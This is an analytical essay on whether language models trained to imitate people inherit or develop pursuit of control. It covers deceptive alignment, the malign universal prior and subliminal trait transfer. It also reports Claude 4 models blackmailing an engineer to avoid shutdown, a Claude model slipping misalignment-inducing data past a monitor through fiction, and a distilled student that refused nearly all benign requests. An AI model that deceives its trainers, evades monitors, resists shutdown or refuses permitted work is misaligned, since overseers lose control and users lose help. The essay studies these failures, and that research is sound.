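A language model could also go wrong by predicting the wrong kind of text. Cohen and Hutter take this argument from Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), which imagines how an AI system built with known methods might rapidly take over. In their version, an imitator treats its own recent actions as the beginning of a story about a superintelligent AI and continues it as such stories usually go, with the AI taking control. The system in Branwen's story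 has a reward to maximise, so it isn't a pure imitator. Cohen and Hutter say that Branwen considers the scenario plausible enough to discuss, rather than likely.

They reply that an imitator would normally have no reason to prefer this explanation of its actions to the true one, which is that its actions resemble what people on Earth write. Someone could deliberately give it the beginning of such a story, as happened with the program ChaosGPT. Even then, the imitator would be imitating a human author, who doesn't know how to take over the world. The author can write that the AI seized the power grid, but executing those words as commands would not seize a real one.

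This reply depends on the imitated author not knowing a workable plan for world domination. Hubinger and colleagues note that a predictive model can exceed the abilities of everyone in its data if its prompt implies that more capable people will exist, because it then predicts what those people would write. And even without such a plan, a story could lead a robot to do serious damage.

### Civilisations inside the predictor's hypotheses

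Paul Christiano's 2016 argument concerns an idealised predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced its data and gives shorter programs more weight. This weighting is called the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, by Mark Xu, explains how a very short program could simulate a whole universe with simple laws, in which intelligent beings might evolve and spread. The beings might realise that predictors in other universes use the universal prior, and try to influence them. They would make part of their own universe reproduce such a predictor's data. Once their program had gained enough weight, they would insert a false prediction that served their interests.

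Christiano argues that this roundabout explanation could be simpler than the obvious one because an ordinary explanation must specify where the data come from as well as the laws of physics, and picking out one camera on one planet takes many bits. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to pick out the same camera, so both explanations need those bits. If the beings instead choose at random from worlds that are worth influencing, a program that made the same random choice without simulating any beings would be simpler still.

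Cohen (2021), in *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, also objected that the beings could not know which part of their universe the program reads as its output, because nothing they observe depends on it. Christiano replied in the comments that they wouldn't need to know, because they could write the data in many places at once, such as in star-sized patterns of matter. He argued that a program would be more likely to read one of those than an arbitrary camera on Earth.

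At one point, Cohen's best guesses came to 96 bits for the explanation with simulated beings and 30 bits for a program that looked directly for predictions worth influencing. That would make the direct program $2^{66}$ times as likely, although he gave wide ranges for most of the figures. Christiano thought it would be simpler for a program to look for signals that such beings had made on purpose, which would make the explanation with simulated beings more likely.

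People still disagree about the argument. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, gives it some credence but has many reservations. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* that no program can compute the universal prior, so the simulated beings could not use it exactly or exactly simulate anyone who did.

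No real imitator can use the universal prior either, so we can learn only a limited amount about neural networks from the argument. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano thinks only that the argument might be correct for the advanced systems people will build. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes a related problem that involves no simulated universes. A network might learn a simple final goal that good prediction helps it achieve. It would then predict well as long as it expected training to correct it, and might stop once it no longer expected that.

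### Deceptive alignment

Evan Hubinger and four co-authors called this kind of behaviour deceptive alignment in a 2019 paper on learned optimisation. In Cohen and Hutter's version for imitators, the network contains a subagent with a goal and these beliefs:

- It is part of a program running on a computer on Earth.
- During training, its outputs affect how the training program changes its parameters.
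- After training, its outputs will affect the outside world.

The subagent predicts people accurately during training so that its parameters, and with them its goal, stay the same. After training, it acts on that goal. Its training loss can be just as low as an honest imitator's, so we cannot detect it from the loss alone.

Cohen and Hutter note that the 2019 paper claimed only that a trained model could have goals of its own, and that its examples were reinforcement learners, which benefit from modeling their effects on the world. Hubinger says the paper's position applies to any kind of machine learning, but Cohen and Hutter think the case for imitators needs its own argument.

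They doubt that an imitator's subagent would form the necessary beliefs. Like the subagent that directs attention, it could explain everything it observes without assuming a world that lasts beyond the current computation. It receives information from the outside world but never observes its outputs changing anything there. To protect its future parameters, it would also have to regard the updated network as itself. No physical fact determines whether the updated network is the same agent, and existing planning programs work without any concept of a self.

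The network therefore need not form these beliefs, but its training text may contain most of them. If that text describes how developers build language models, the network can learn that training changes a model's parameters and that people later use the finished model. It might also apply those facts to itself.

### Could a rock do the subagent's job?

Cohen and Hutter also object that training would tend to remove the subagent even if it appeared. To predict people accurately, the network must have a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the subagent's only important job is to let that part run and approve its answer every time. They say this takes no intelligence, so training should replace the subagent with a constant "yes".

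A small model helps to test this. Suppose the imitating part gives an action probability $h(a)$ and the subagent would prefer to give it $o(a)$. The subagent controls a number $g$ between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the imitating part gets:

$$q(a)=g\,h(a)+(1-g)\,o(a),\qquad g=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $z$ is the signal that the subagent sends, and a higher $z$ means fuller approval. If the courier takes action $a$, the slope of the log loss with respect to this signal is

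$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}=-\,g(1-g)\,\frac{h(a)-o(a)}{q(a)}$$

If the subagent would have given her action zero probability, the slope is $-(1-g)$. At an approval weight of $g = 0.9999$, the slope is only $-0.0001$, which slightly pushes the subagent to approve more in the recorded situations. This push approaches zero as $g$ approaches 1. The formula creates no pressure to approve in situations that are missing from the file.

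So in this model, gradient descent on the log loss does not dismantle a subagent that already approves every time. Cohen and Hutter say that the update to the subagent's parameters is very unlikely to be exactly zero. That is plausible for a real network, where many parts are connected, but here the pressure to change those parameters can be arbitrarily small.

Other features of training could still remove the subagent. Many training programs shrink every parameter slightly at each step unless the gradient of the loss counteracts it. If each step shrinks a parameter by one part in 100,000, a parameter that does nothing for prediction falls to 37% of its size after 100,000 steps and to less than 1% after 500,000. This would happen to the parameters that determine when the subagent stops approving, since they do nothing for prediction. Cohen and Hutter also expect training to put the subagent's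 part of the network to better use, such as identifying exceptions to the imitating part's answers.

The two parts might overlap, though, since predicting people and pursuing a goal both involve planning. Cohen and Hutter compare such a network to one that has learned to identify the subject of an image and the artist of a recording. If its developers stop training it on recordings, its ability to name artists will fade as the shared parameters adapt to images. Cohen and Hutter expect the subagent's unused abilities to fade in the same way.

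But the network might still use most of the subagent's abilities. It would need planning to predict people, and knowledge of AI training to predict text about AI, so the log loss would preserve both. Only the switch between approving and acting would not be preserved this way, and it might be a small part of the network. Cohen and Hutter say that their argument is "not a knockdown argument" and that it depends on the network's architecture. I think it gives good reason to expect long training to remove a useless subagent, but much weaker reason to expect it to remove a small switch attached to useful machinery.

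Cohen and colleagues' conservative imitator does not rely on this argument, because a deceptive model cannot override the true one while both are among the imitator's top models.

### Testing for an inner goal

Experiments on this question need base models, which are trained only to predict text. Chat models are usually also trained with reinforcement learning, so a chat model that deceives its developers may have learned to do so from rewards.

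Even in a base model, deceptive text is weak evidence of an inner goal. An accurate predictor will often continue a story about a scheming AI with more scheming, because that is how people write such stories. Suppose the AI turns on its makers in 30% of human stories with a certain beginning. A base model that writes this ending 30% of the time is imitating well. If it does so 60% of the time, it has made an error, but the error could come from too little data or a misread prompt. An inner goal would be a better explanation if the errors served the same end in many unrelated contexts and appeared only when the model's input contained evidence that training was over.

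The rock argument is easier to test. Researchers can train a network to predict text normally except when a trigger appears, then continue training it on ordinary text without the trigger and measure how quickly the triggered behaviour fades. They can vary the rate of parameter shrinkage and how much the triggered behaviour relies on the machinery needed for prediction. Rapid fading would support Cohen and Hutter's argument. If the behaviour persisted, that would count against their argument, but it would not show that predictive training creates such behaviour, because the researchers had trained it in deliberately.

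## Does an imitator copy its demonstrator's pursuit of control?

If a demonstrator gathers money, access or influence, a perfect imitator will gather them equally well, even without a goal of its own, as long as the world responds to both in the same way. Log loss rewards the imitator for copying this behaviour, not for what the behaviour achieves.

### Two diagrams, one set of probabilities

Suppose some of the courier's customers live behind a gate that locks whenever it closes. On one working day in ten she has a second delivery there in the afternoon, and on those mornings she props the gate open so that she can get back in. Let $S$ be the morning's situation, including her delivery list, $A$ whether she props the gate, $X$ whether it is open that afternoon, and $W$ her own utility, which is higher when parcels arrive on time. Her decision has this diagram, with a further arrow from $S$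 to $W$:

$$S \to A \to X \to W$$

There is a path from the demonstrator's decision through the gate to her utility, so she can have an instrumental control incentive over the gate. She has one on delivery days, because her parcel would be late if she propped the gate open and somebody shut it again.

The imitator's diagram contains the same decision of hers, but only as something to predict:

$$S \to A \to U \leftarrow Q \to B \to X'$$

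Here $B$ is whether the robot props the gate, and $X'$ is the state of the gate on the robot's rounds. Her utility is missing, and no path runs from $X'$ to the log score $U$. But the score is highest when the imitator's probabilities $q(a\mid s)$ equal hers, and hers are what they are because she wants to get back in. The chance that the robot leaves the gate open is

$$\Pr(X'=\text{open})=\sum_s \Pr(s)\sum_a q(a\mid s)\,\Pr(\text{open}\mid s,a)$$

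When $q=p$, this is the chance that she leaves the gate open. The same reasoning applies to the balance in a trader's account or the number of passwords an office worker collects. The formula does not include the demonstrator's reasons. A courier who propped the gate open on the same mornings out of habit would produce the same file and the same imitator.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, apply this to language models. They count a system as goal-directed if it prefers some outcomes to others, all else being equal. By that standard, a classifier trained on log loss is not goal-directed, but it would be if its developers artificially doubled the weight of one class. A model of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor either, but the text it generates often looks agentic, "because humans are agents".

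### When the gate stops mattering

We can tell habit from purpose with an experiment, but not from the file alone. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

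Their main example is a mouse on an icy floor. The mouse has a 75% chance of ending up on the side it chooses, and the cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right, so going right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time. If experimenters change the odds so that the cheese is on the left 90% of the time, and the mouse learns of this, it goes left and still succeeds 70% of the time. A copy trained only on the mouse's old choices would keep going right and succeed 30% of the time.

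Now suppose the landlord removes the lock, so that anyone can push the gate open. The courier stops propping it open as soon as she finds out. The imitator's behavior depends on its data, as the table shows. The last column adds a robot trained on rewards for its own punctual deliveries, with a small penalty for the time that propping takes.

| Change | Courier | Imitator, not retrained | Imitator, retrained on her new mornings | Reward-trained robot, retrained |
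|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock removed; no such day in the old file | Stops | Probably continues | Stops, perhaps slowly | Stops |
| Lock removed; old file shows what she did when it was broken | Stops | Stops, if it can see the lock | Stops | Stops |
| Gate now opens by itself, but only for robots | Continues | Continues | Continues | Stops |

Retraining can be slow to change the imitator's behavior if its inputs don't include the state of the lock. Four years of records, at 250 working days a year, contain about 100 mornings on which she propped the gate. After another year, the file also has 25 mornings with an afternoon delivery on which she did not. The best single prediction for such mornings is then a 100/125 probability that she props the gate, so the new imitator still props it on 80% of them. The firm could avoid this by discarding the old records or recording the state of the lock.

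The last row shows the difference between copying and pursuing. Propping the gate no longer helps the robot, but it still helps the courier, so she keeps doing it and every new file trains the imitator to do the same. Retraining makes an imitator respond to what the demonstrator's actions achieve, and to what its own actions achieve only where the two are the same.

Kenton and colleagues similarly count a thermostat together with its design process as an agent. The thermostat won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. They say the same of a frozen policy from reinforcement learning and the training that produced it. If we extend this to imitation, the courier and the imitator that copies her together form the system that pursues an open gate.

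Kenton and colleagues warn that analysing incentives from a diagram is reliable only if the rules governing the non-decision variables do not adapt to one another. Their example is a recommender that maximises predicted clicks instead of real ones. Its diagram shows no incentive to shift users' opinions. But if its developers learned the click predictions from past users, the recommender's policy depends on how content shifts opinions, and it may systematically steer users' opinions.

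The imitation diagram has the same weakness whenever the demonstrator is an agent. It shows the courier's action as an ordinary event, although her rule for acting depends on how the gate works. The theorem about the log score still holds, since nothing the robot does to the gate changes its loss. But the robot's lack of an instrumental control incentive does not imply that its influence on the gate is accidental.

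A better imitator also looks more like an agent. If a language model is given text saying that the gate no longer locks, it would be accurate to predict that a courier would leave the gate alone. An imitator that copied people exactly in every situation would also copy how they adapt to news, and Kenton and colleagues point out that natural language is an easy way to tell people that the consequences of their actions have changed. An imitator that generalises well could therefore pass much of their test for agency while pursuing only its demonstrators' goals.

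### What else passes from demonstrator to imitator

The gate example assumes that the imitator learns only the recorded actions. But fine-tuning (further training an existing model on a smaller set of examples) can pass on traits that don't appear in the examples.

Cloud and colleagues reported the strangest case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design:

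1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
2. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. A student model trains on the remaining answers, without seeing the instruction about cats. Its loss is the ordinary log loss.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often says "cat".

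The size of the effect depends on the training method. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. A student whose weights were all free to change named the cat 3% of the time. Another student kept its original weights and learned only an add-on, called a LoRA adapter, of the smallest possible size. It named the cat 87% of the time.

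Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile and comes from such adapters. In their tests, it also depended on context. One student, trained under standing instructions that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers under the same instructions, 13% with no instructions, and 1% under instructions that called it Qwen. Feng and colleagues dispute the explanation based on adapters. They found that more data and other constraints on training, such as penalties for large changes to the weights, also strengthen the transfer. They suspect that constrained training favours simple solutions, and that the simplest way to match the teacher's numbers is to become more like the teacher.

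A fondness for cats is very different from a strategy for gaining power. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from an instructed teacher in only one of four models, and none for a more complex bias, the belief that AI is superior to humans. These experiments show that a low log loss on harmless-looking data doesn't determine what else a student learns, but they give little reason to expect a student to learn its teacher's plans from number sequences.

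Bad conduct spreads more readily from demonstrations to other domains. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour et al., 2026) builds on the discovery that GPT-4o gives malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on deliberately insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) suggests this happens because misbehaving in general reaches a lower loss than misbehaving only in the domain of the examples, though a model can learn to do either. The spread is also fairly regular. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how strongly a trait appeared in the training domain and in another domain. For each pair of domains, the results from different model families and sizes fell close to one line on a rescaled graph ($R^2=0.97$).

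Developers can screen the examples, but screening can miss harmful ones. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues told a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned, and let it practise against a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Given enough attempts, it got such data past the monitor, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The setup deliberately favoured the Claude model, so the result shows that such data exist, but not that they are common.

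### Blackmail, advice and stories

The closest evidence on inherited pursuit of control comes from fictional dilemmas in which a model can, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, as Claude 4 models sometimes did. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that safety training had covered chats but not situations where the model acts with tools, so the model fell back on what it had learned from predicting text. It seemed to treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and to act like the AIs in such stories. Consistent with this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

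They then compared several kinds of supervised training:

| Training data | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 transcripts of an AI declining to misbehave in similar dilemmas | Misconduct averaged over three tests | 22% | 15% |
| Similar transcripts in which the AI also reasons about its values | Same | 22% | About 3% |
| Documents about Claude's constitution, with stories of AIs behaving well | Blackmail | 65% | 19% |

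The AI declined in both sets of transcripts, so the large difference between the first two rows came from the reasoning around the choice. To get that reasoning, the researchers gave the model that wrote the answers extra instructions about ethics, then deleted those instructions before training. The cat experiment used a similar method, but here the trait is visible in the text.

Training on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice took far less data. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of advice reduced the rate of misconduct to around 1%, as did about 85 million tokens of reasoned refusals. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate was 19%.

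These results support the idea that models inherit conduct from characters in their training text, as well as from recorded actions. They don't fully isolate the cause, because Claude Sonnet 4 had already been through reinforcement learning and Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which features of the stories matter. Kutasov and colleagues also say their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

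### Statements about people instead of imitations of them

One response is to stop training models to write as people do. LawZero, the non-profit behind Scientist AI, argues that even a perfect replica of a human scientist would have agency that its makers could not control, and mentions Robert Oppenheimer's reputation as a skilled manipulator.

Its alternative, the predictor that judges whether statements are true, also needs different training data. A process called contextualisation records direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven mathematical results as facts. It records everything else as communications, noting who wrote each one, when and where. If the courier writes "the gate has to stay open all day", the process records that she wrote those words on Tuesday morning. The model then has to estimate whether her statement is true.

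Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate the difference with an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on this text would tend to repeat the claim, while a model trained on contextualised records would learn more about the people making it. By the same reasoning, a thousand messages from people demanding more access would teach the second model that people demand access, without training it to make such demands itself.

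The predictor must still represent people's aims, because those aims help to explain what they write and do. Someone could ask it how likely the courier is to prop the gate this morning and have a robot prop it with that probability. This would recreate the imitator, including the courier's pursuit of an open gate. Fornasiere and colleagues want to prevent public users from doing this by refusing questions about how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to synthesise LSD. The protection therefore depends on how people query the predictor as well as on its training. Bengio and colleagues list empirically validating measures for contextualisation as an open problem.

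### Living with human motives

The opposite response is to accept human motives and try to choose good ones. People have long dealt with ambition, greed and stubbornness in one another, and have built locks, audits and courts to contain them. The strongest support for this view is Cohen and Hutter's argument that very few people would accept human extinction. Kutasov and colleagues put a version of this approach into practice. Many of their stories show an AI setting healthy boundaries and managing self-criticism. They hope the model will generalise as "a healthy human psychology might".

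But the effects of a motive that is tolerable in one person can add up across many copies. The courier leaves the gate open one day in ten. If 20 robots worked the same route and each independently left it open equally often, at least one would leave it open on 88% of days ($1-0.9^{20}$), and the lock would give the residents little protection.

People also restrain themselves partly because of consequences. A courier who is fined for propping the gate open will probably stop, but a copy of her will continue unless its data show how she responds to fines. This rigidity also has an advantage, since the copy won't invent new ways through the gate when it gets an opportunity she never had. As imitators get better at predicting what people would do in unfamiliar situations, they should become easier to deter but also quicker to take such opportunities.

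## Which stages of language-model training meet the conditions?

The early stages of language-model training teach the model to imitate a fixed dataset. Later stages train it on text it wrote itself, and some score that text by its results.

### Pretraining and written demonstrations

Within a single training run, pretraining meets the first four conditions. The training program scores each next-token prediction by log loss, then continues with the actual next token in the training text, whatever the network predicted, so the network never receives its own output as input. Both the inputs and the correct answers come from that text, and gradient descent does not calculate any effect of a prediction on either.

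The demonstrator here is everyone who wrote the corpus. Some of those people now read the output of earlier models, so the next corpus may describe slightly different writers. As with the courier who picked up the robot's habits, an earlier model gains nothing from this, because its training is over. Developers can compare saved versions on held-out text without creating an incentive, since that text already exists. They would break the fourth condition if they compared versions by how people responded to them after release.

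Fine-tuning on written demonstrations uses the same loss on a smaller set of good answers. It meets the same four conditions as long as the writers don't work from the model's own drafts. If they do, a draft can influence the answer that a later round of training treats as correct.

The demonstrations can also come from another model. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a small model, Qwen3-8B-Base, that was fine-tuned on a larger model's answers to 400,000 prompts and then scored 60% on a competition mathematics test. The lab estimated that reaching 70% this way would take about two million prompts. The small model reached 70% with about 77,000 further prompts when it wrote its own answers and a stronger model graded every token.

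### On-policy distillation

That second method breaks the first condition, because the student's early tokens determine the text on which the teacher later scores it. The second and third conditions still hold, because the teacher's weights don't change and its next-token probabilities depend only on the text so far.

The fourth condition depends on how training assigns credit. Let $r_k$ be the logarithm of the teacher's probability for token $k$ divided by the student's. Training can credit the token at position $t$ with

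$$G_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r_k$$

where $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. If $\gamma=0$, each token gets credit only for its own score. If $\gamma=1$, it also gets full credit for every later score, and the student is minimising the reverse KL over whole trajectories. Only credit for later tokens rewards steering. With $\gamma=0$ the student still influences its later situations, but, as in a single round of DAgger, training does not reward it for doing so.

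In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) used the version with full credit and saw students drift towards text on which they could easily agree with the teacher. On average, each further token adds a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so a student can lower its total loss by stopping early. If each token adds 0.1 nats, a 100-token answer has a loss of 10 nats, while an empty one has a loss of zero. Gu and colleagues note that this made students produce empty responses. Small students also produced repeated phrases that the teacher scored highly.

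MiniLLM addresses the first problem by averaging the later scores instead of adding them, which removes the advantage of short answers. It addresses the second by letting the teacher choose a fifth of the tokens during sampling. Students trained with these corrections outperformed students trained by ordinary distillation on instruction-following tests. But the training still rewards a token for leading to text on which the student and teacher agree.

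Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, call this the future agreement bias. They prove that full credit has the same effect on each update as scoring tokens one at a time against a distorted teacher:

$$\bar p(v)\;\propto\;p(v)\,e^{-D(v)}$$

Here $p(v)$ is the real teacher's probability for token $v$, and $D(v)$ is the reverse KL between the current student and the teacher over the tokens after $v$. The earlier formula for the best policy under trajectory-level KL has the same form. But $D(v)$ depends on the current student, so the bias affects training from the first update, even if the student could eventually copy the teacher exactly.

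The example is a path through a tree with 15 forks. The teacher goes left with probability 0.9999 at the first fork and, if it went left there, does the same at every later fork. If it took the wrong first turn, it chooses evenly at every later fork. A new student chooses evenly at every fork, so it matches the teacher exactly after a wrong first turn. After the correct first turn, it disagrees with the teacher by 3.9 nats at each of the 14 remaining forks, or about 55 nats in total. The distorted teacher therefore gives the correct first turn a probability of about $2\times10^{-20}$.

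Strauss and colleagues trained a transformer on this task. Training with full credit first led it to take the wrong turn almost every time, and it recovered only after it had learned the later forks. When each token was scored alone, the transformer quickly matched the teacher. They also prove that, in a version where the teacher's error rate falls as $e^{-L}$ with the depth $L$, token-by-token training needs on the order of $L\ln L$ updates, while full credit needs a number that grows exponentially with $L^2$.

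The same bias can affect ordinary conversation. Strauss and colleagues trained a Qwen3-1.7B student on 6,000 requests, half of them harmful, with a Qwen3-8B teacher that refused 17.5% of the benign ones. With full credit, the student learned to refuse nearly all the benign requests. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the two models' predictions have little room to differ. Scoring each token alone moved the student's refusal rates towards the teacher's.

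A student with several teachers can still steer even at the exact optimum. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the policy with the lowest average reverse KL takes a weighted geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities for each token, then gives more weight to tokens after which the teachers agree more closely. Suppose two equally weighted teachers each go left half the time. After a left turn, they agree completely. After a right turn, there are two possible actions, and one teacher gives the first a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1. The best student goes left 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for each teacher.

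In some comparisons, full credit does better than scoring tokens alone. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) distilled a 70-billion-parameter model into an 8-billion-parameter one, and full credit reduced the KL divergence faster. But that divergence covered whole sequences, and a student can lower it by steering towards text on which the models agree, as well as by copying the teacher. Strauss and colleagues also describe tasks where the bias towards such text helps, because the text happens to lead to correct answers.

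In practice, developers mostly ignore later tokens when scoring each token, to reduce cost and keep training stable. Thinking Machines Lab sets the discount factor to zero. It says higher values are "more mathematically correct" but did not improve its results. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a worst-case bound on the variance of the updates. When answers become ten times longer, the bound grows 100-fold if each token is scored alone and 10,000-fold if each token gets full credit for later ones. In a toy navigation task, a policy trained with full credit drifted without consistently approaching its target.

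A student can get stuck repeating itself even when each token is scored alone. Fu and colleagues show that the teacher, given the repeated text, also predicts more repetition, so the student gets little penalty for continuing. If each token were also credited with its effect on later scores, the student could be rewarded for starting the loop too.

### Keeping the samples that worked

Another common method is to let a model attempt many tasks, keep the successful attempts and fine-tune on them with log loss. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) lists STaR and ReST as examples. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but the attempts are chosen for the training file based on their consequences.

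Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, explain the connection. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy that made the attempts, $\tau$ one complete attempt, and $R(\tau)$ its reward, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If $\pi_0$ could have produced every attempt that a new policy $\pi$ might make, the new policy's success rate is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}R(\tau)\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_0}\!\left[\left(1+\ln\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\right)R(\tau)\right]$$

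The step comes from $u\ge 1+\ln u$, as *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets out, which is the inequality that showed KL divergence is never negative. Since $R$ is zero for failures, only the kept attempts contribute to the right-hand side. If $S$ is the share of attempts kept, the right-hand side equals

$$S\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{kept}}\big[\ln\pi(\tau)\big]+\text{constant}$$

The expectation is minus the log loss on the kept attempts. Minimising that loss therefore maximises a lower bound on expected reward. The bound is exact at $\pi=\pi_0$.

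Suppose the courier's robot props the gate open on one run in ten, whatever the morning is like. It delivers on time in 95% of those runs and 76% of the others. The firm keeps only the on-time runs and trains a new imitator on them. The gate is propped open in 12.2% of these runs, so the new imitator props it open on 12.2% of its own. The on-time rate rises from 77.9% to 78.3%, slightly above the 78.1% that the bound guarantees.

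The path that produced this change starts with the old robot's action $B$. It runs through the outcome $E$ and the firm's decision to keep the run, $K$, to the new imitator's score $U'$:

$$B \to E \to K \to U'$$

The firm closed the file before training the new imitator, so the imitator's prediction is not on this path. Within one round, the imitator has no instrumental control incentive over the gate. But the procedure as a whole breaks the fourth condition, because it favours actions for their effects.

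Training longer on the same file would leave the rate at 12.2%. Repeated rounds keep raising it because each new file comes from the latest robot, and each selection multiplies the odds of propping by 95/76, or 1.25.

| Rounds of selection | Share of runs with the gate propped open |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 12% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 20 | 91% |

The courier's habit has become a strategy for arriving on time, even though every round used log loss. Filtering recordings of people would start the same process, but the process would stop after one round if the firm never collected the imitator's own attempts.

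Qin and Springenberg also propose a variant that gives more weight to kept attempts that are more likely under the current policy than under $\pi_0$. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) explains that this helps because the plain bound loosens as the model moves away from the policy that made the attempts. In the gate example, recalculating the weights without any limit would have the same expected effect as collecting a fresh file, so a firm could get the effect of repeated rounds from old recordings. The published version limits this by keeping the weights between 0.2 and 1.8.

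### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning drops the file and rewards the model for the results of its own outputs. Developers often add a penalty for departing from the base policy, which is the imitator that the earlier stages produced. For a reward $r(y)$ on an output $y$, the model maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $\beta$ is the price, in reward, of each nat of divergence. This expression equals a constant minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where

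$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the imitator with its probabilities tilted towards rewarded outputs. If the reward is 1 for an on-time delivery, propping the gate is worth 0.19 on average. With $\beta=0.1$, the original robot would end up propping it on 43% of runs, and with $\beta=0.02$ on 99.9%. Repeated selection is closely related. In this example, $n$ rounds produce the same policy as a KL penalty with $\beta=1/n$ and the logarithm of the success rate as the reward.

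If the imitator gives an output zero probability, the penalty keeps its probability at zero, however large its reward. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues argue that the penalty may still fail as a safeguard, because it measures the distance from an imitator of the trusted person rather than from the person.

The imitator gave running a red light a probability of 0.0001. An agent that always runs the light at one particular junction, and otherwise copies the imitator, has a reverse KL of only 9.2 nats from the imitator but an infinite reverse KL from the courier, who never runs a red light. When the imitator acts alone, its error creates a small risk at each junction. Reward training can turn the same error into a regular practice if running the light earns more reward.

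Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an ideal Bayesian imitator that uses the universal prior, which favours shorter programs. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Choose a simple event that has never happened, such as the first morning on which both roads at the fork are closed.
2. For every program that might describe the demonstrator, there is another that behaves identically until the event and then pursues the reward.
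3. No data from before the event can tell the two apart. If the second program is 30 bits longer, it keeps about $2^{-30}$ of the first one's weight.
4. An agent can wait for the event and then follow the second program. Its total divergence from the imitator is at most about 30 bits, or 21 nats, however long it continues.

More demonstrations help very little. They rule out events that have already happened, but as they accumulate, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex only extremely slowly. The penalty therefore does not rule out a policy that gets nearly the maximum reward, even if the demonstrator would never have acted that way.

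To look for this effect in a real model, Cohen and colleagues had an agent play a teacher talking with a student and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The Mixtral base model generated those replies and also served as the base policy. They limited the agent's total divergence from this policy to either 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token episode.

The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half a point, so an agent received a steady reward when both sides stayed silent. Most of an agent's divergence from the base model came at the start, because after a few silent turns the base model also assigned a high probability to silence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the base model's teacher above the 20-nat agent's in 89% of pairs, and above the 10-nat agent's in 85%. In longer conversations, the agents stayed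 silent at least as often, although the same limit on total divergence allowed less divergence per token.

Ten nats correspond to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers keep answering with silence in even that share of real teaching conversations, so the agents had probably moved further from people than from the imitator. The experiment used only a few runs on Mixtral, which is now an old model and is not an ideal Bayesian. It also didn't test the claim that reward-maximising strategies are simple in general. But it supports the main practical point, that reward training can select simple behaviour that an imitator has merely failed to rule out.

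As a remedy, they propose measuring the penalty against the conservative imitator that asks for help. As long as the true demonstrator stays among its top models, that imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so a divergence limit measured from the imitator is at least as strict as one measured from the demonstrator.

### Learning what the grader wants

Reward training can also change what a model responds to. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A model can earn high rewards without doing this if it has learned behaviour that works well on each task.

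Their test changes the model's beliefs and measures how its behaviour changes. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

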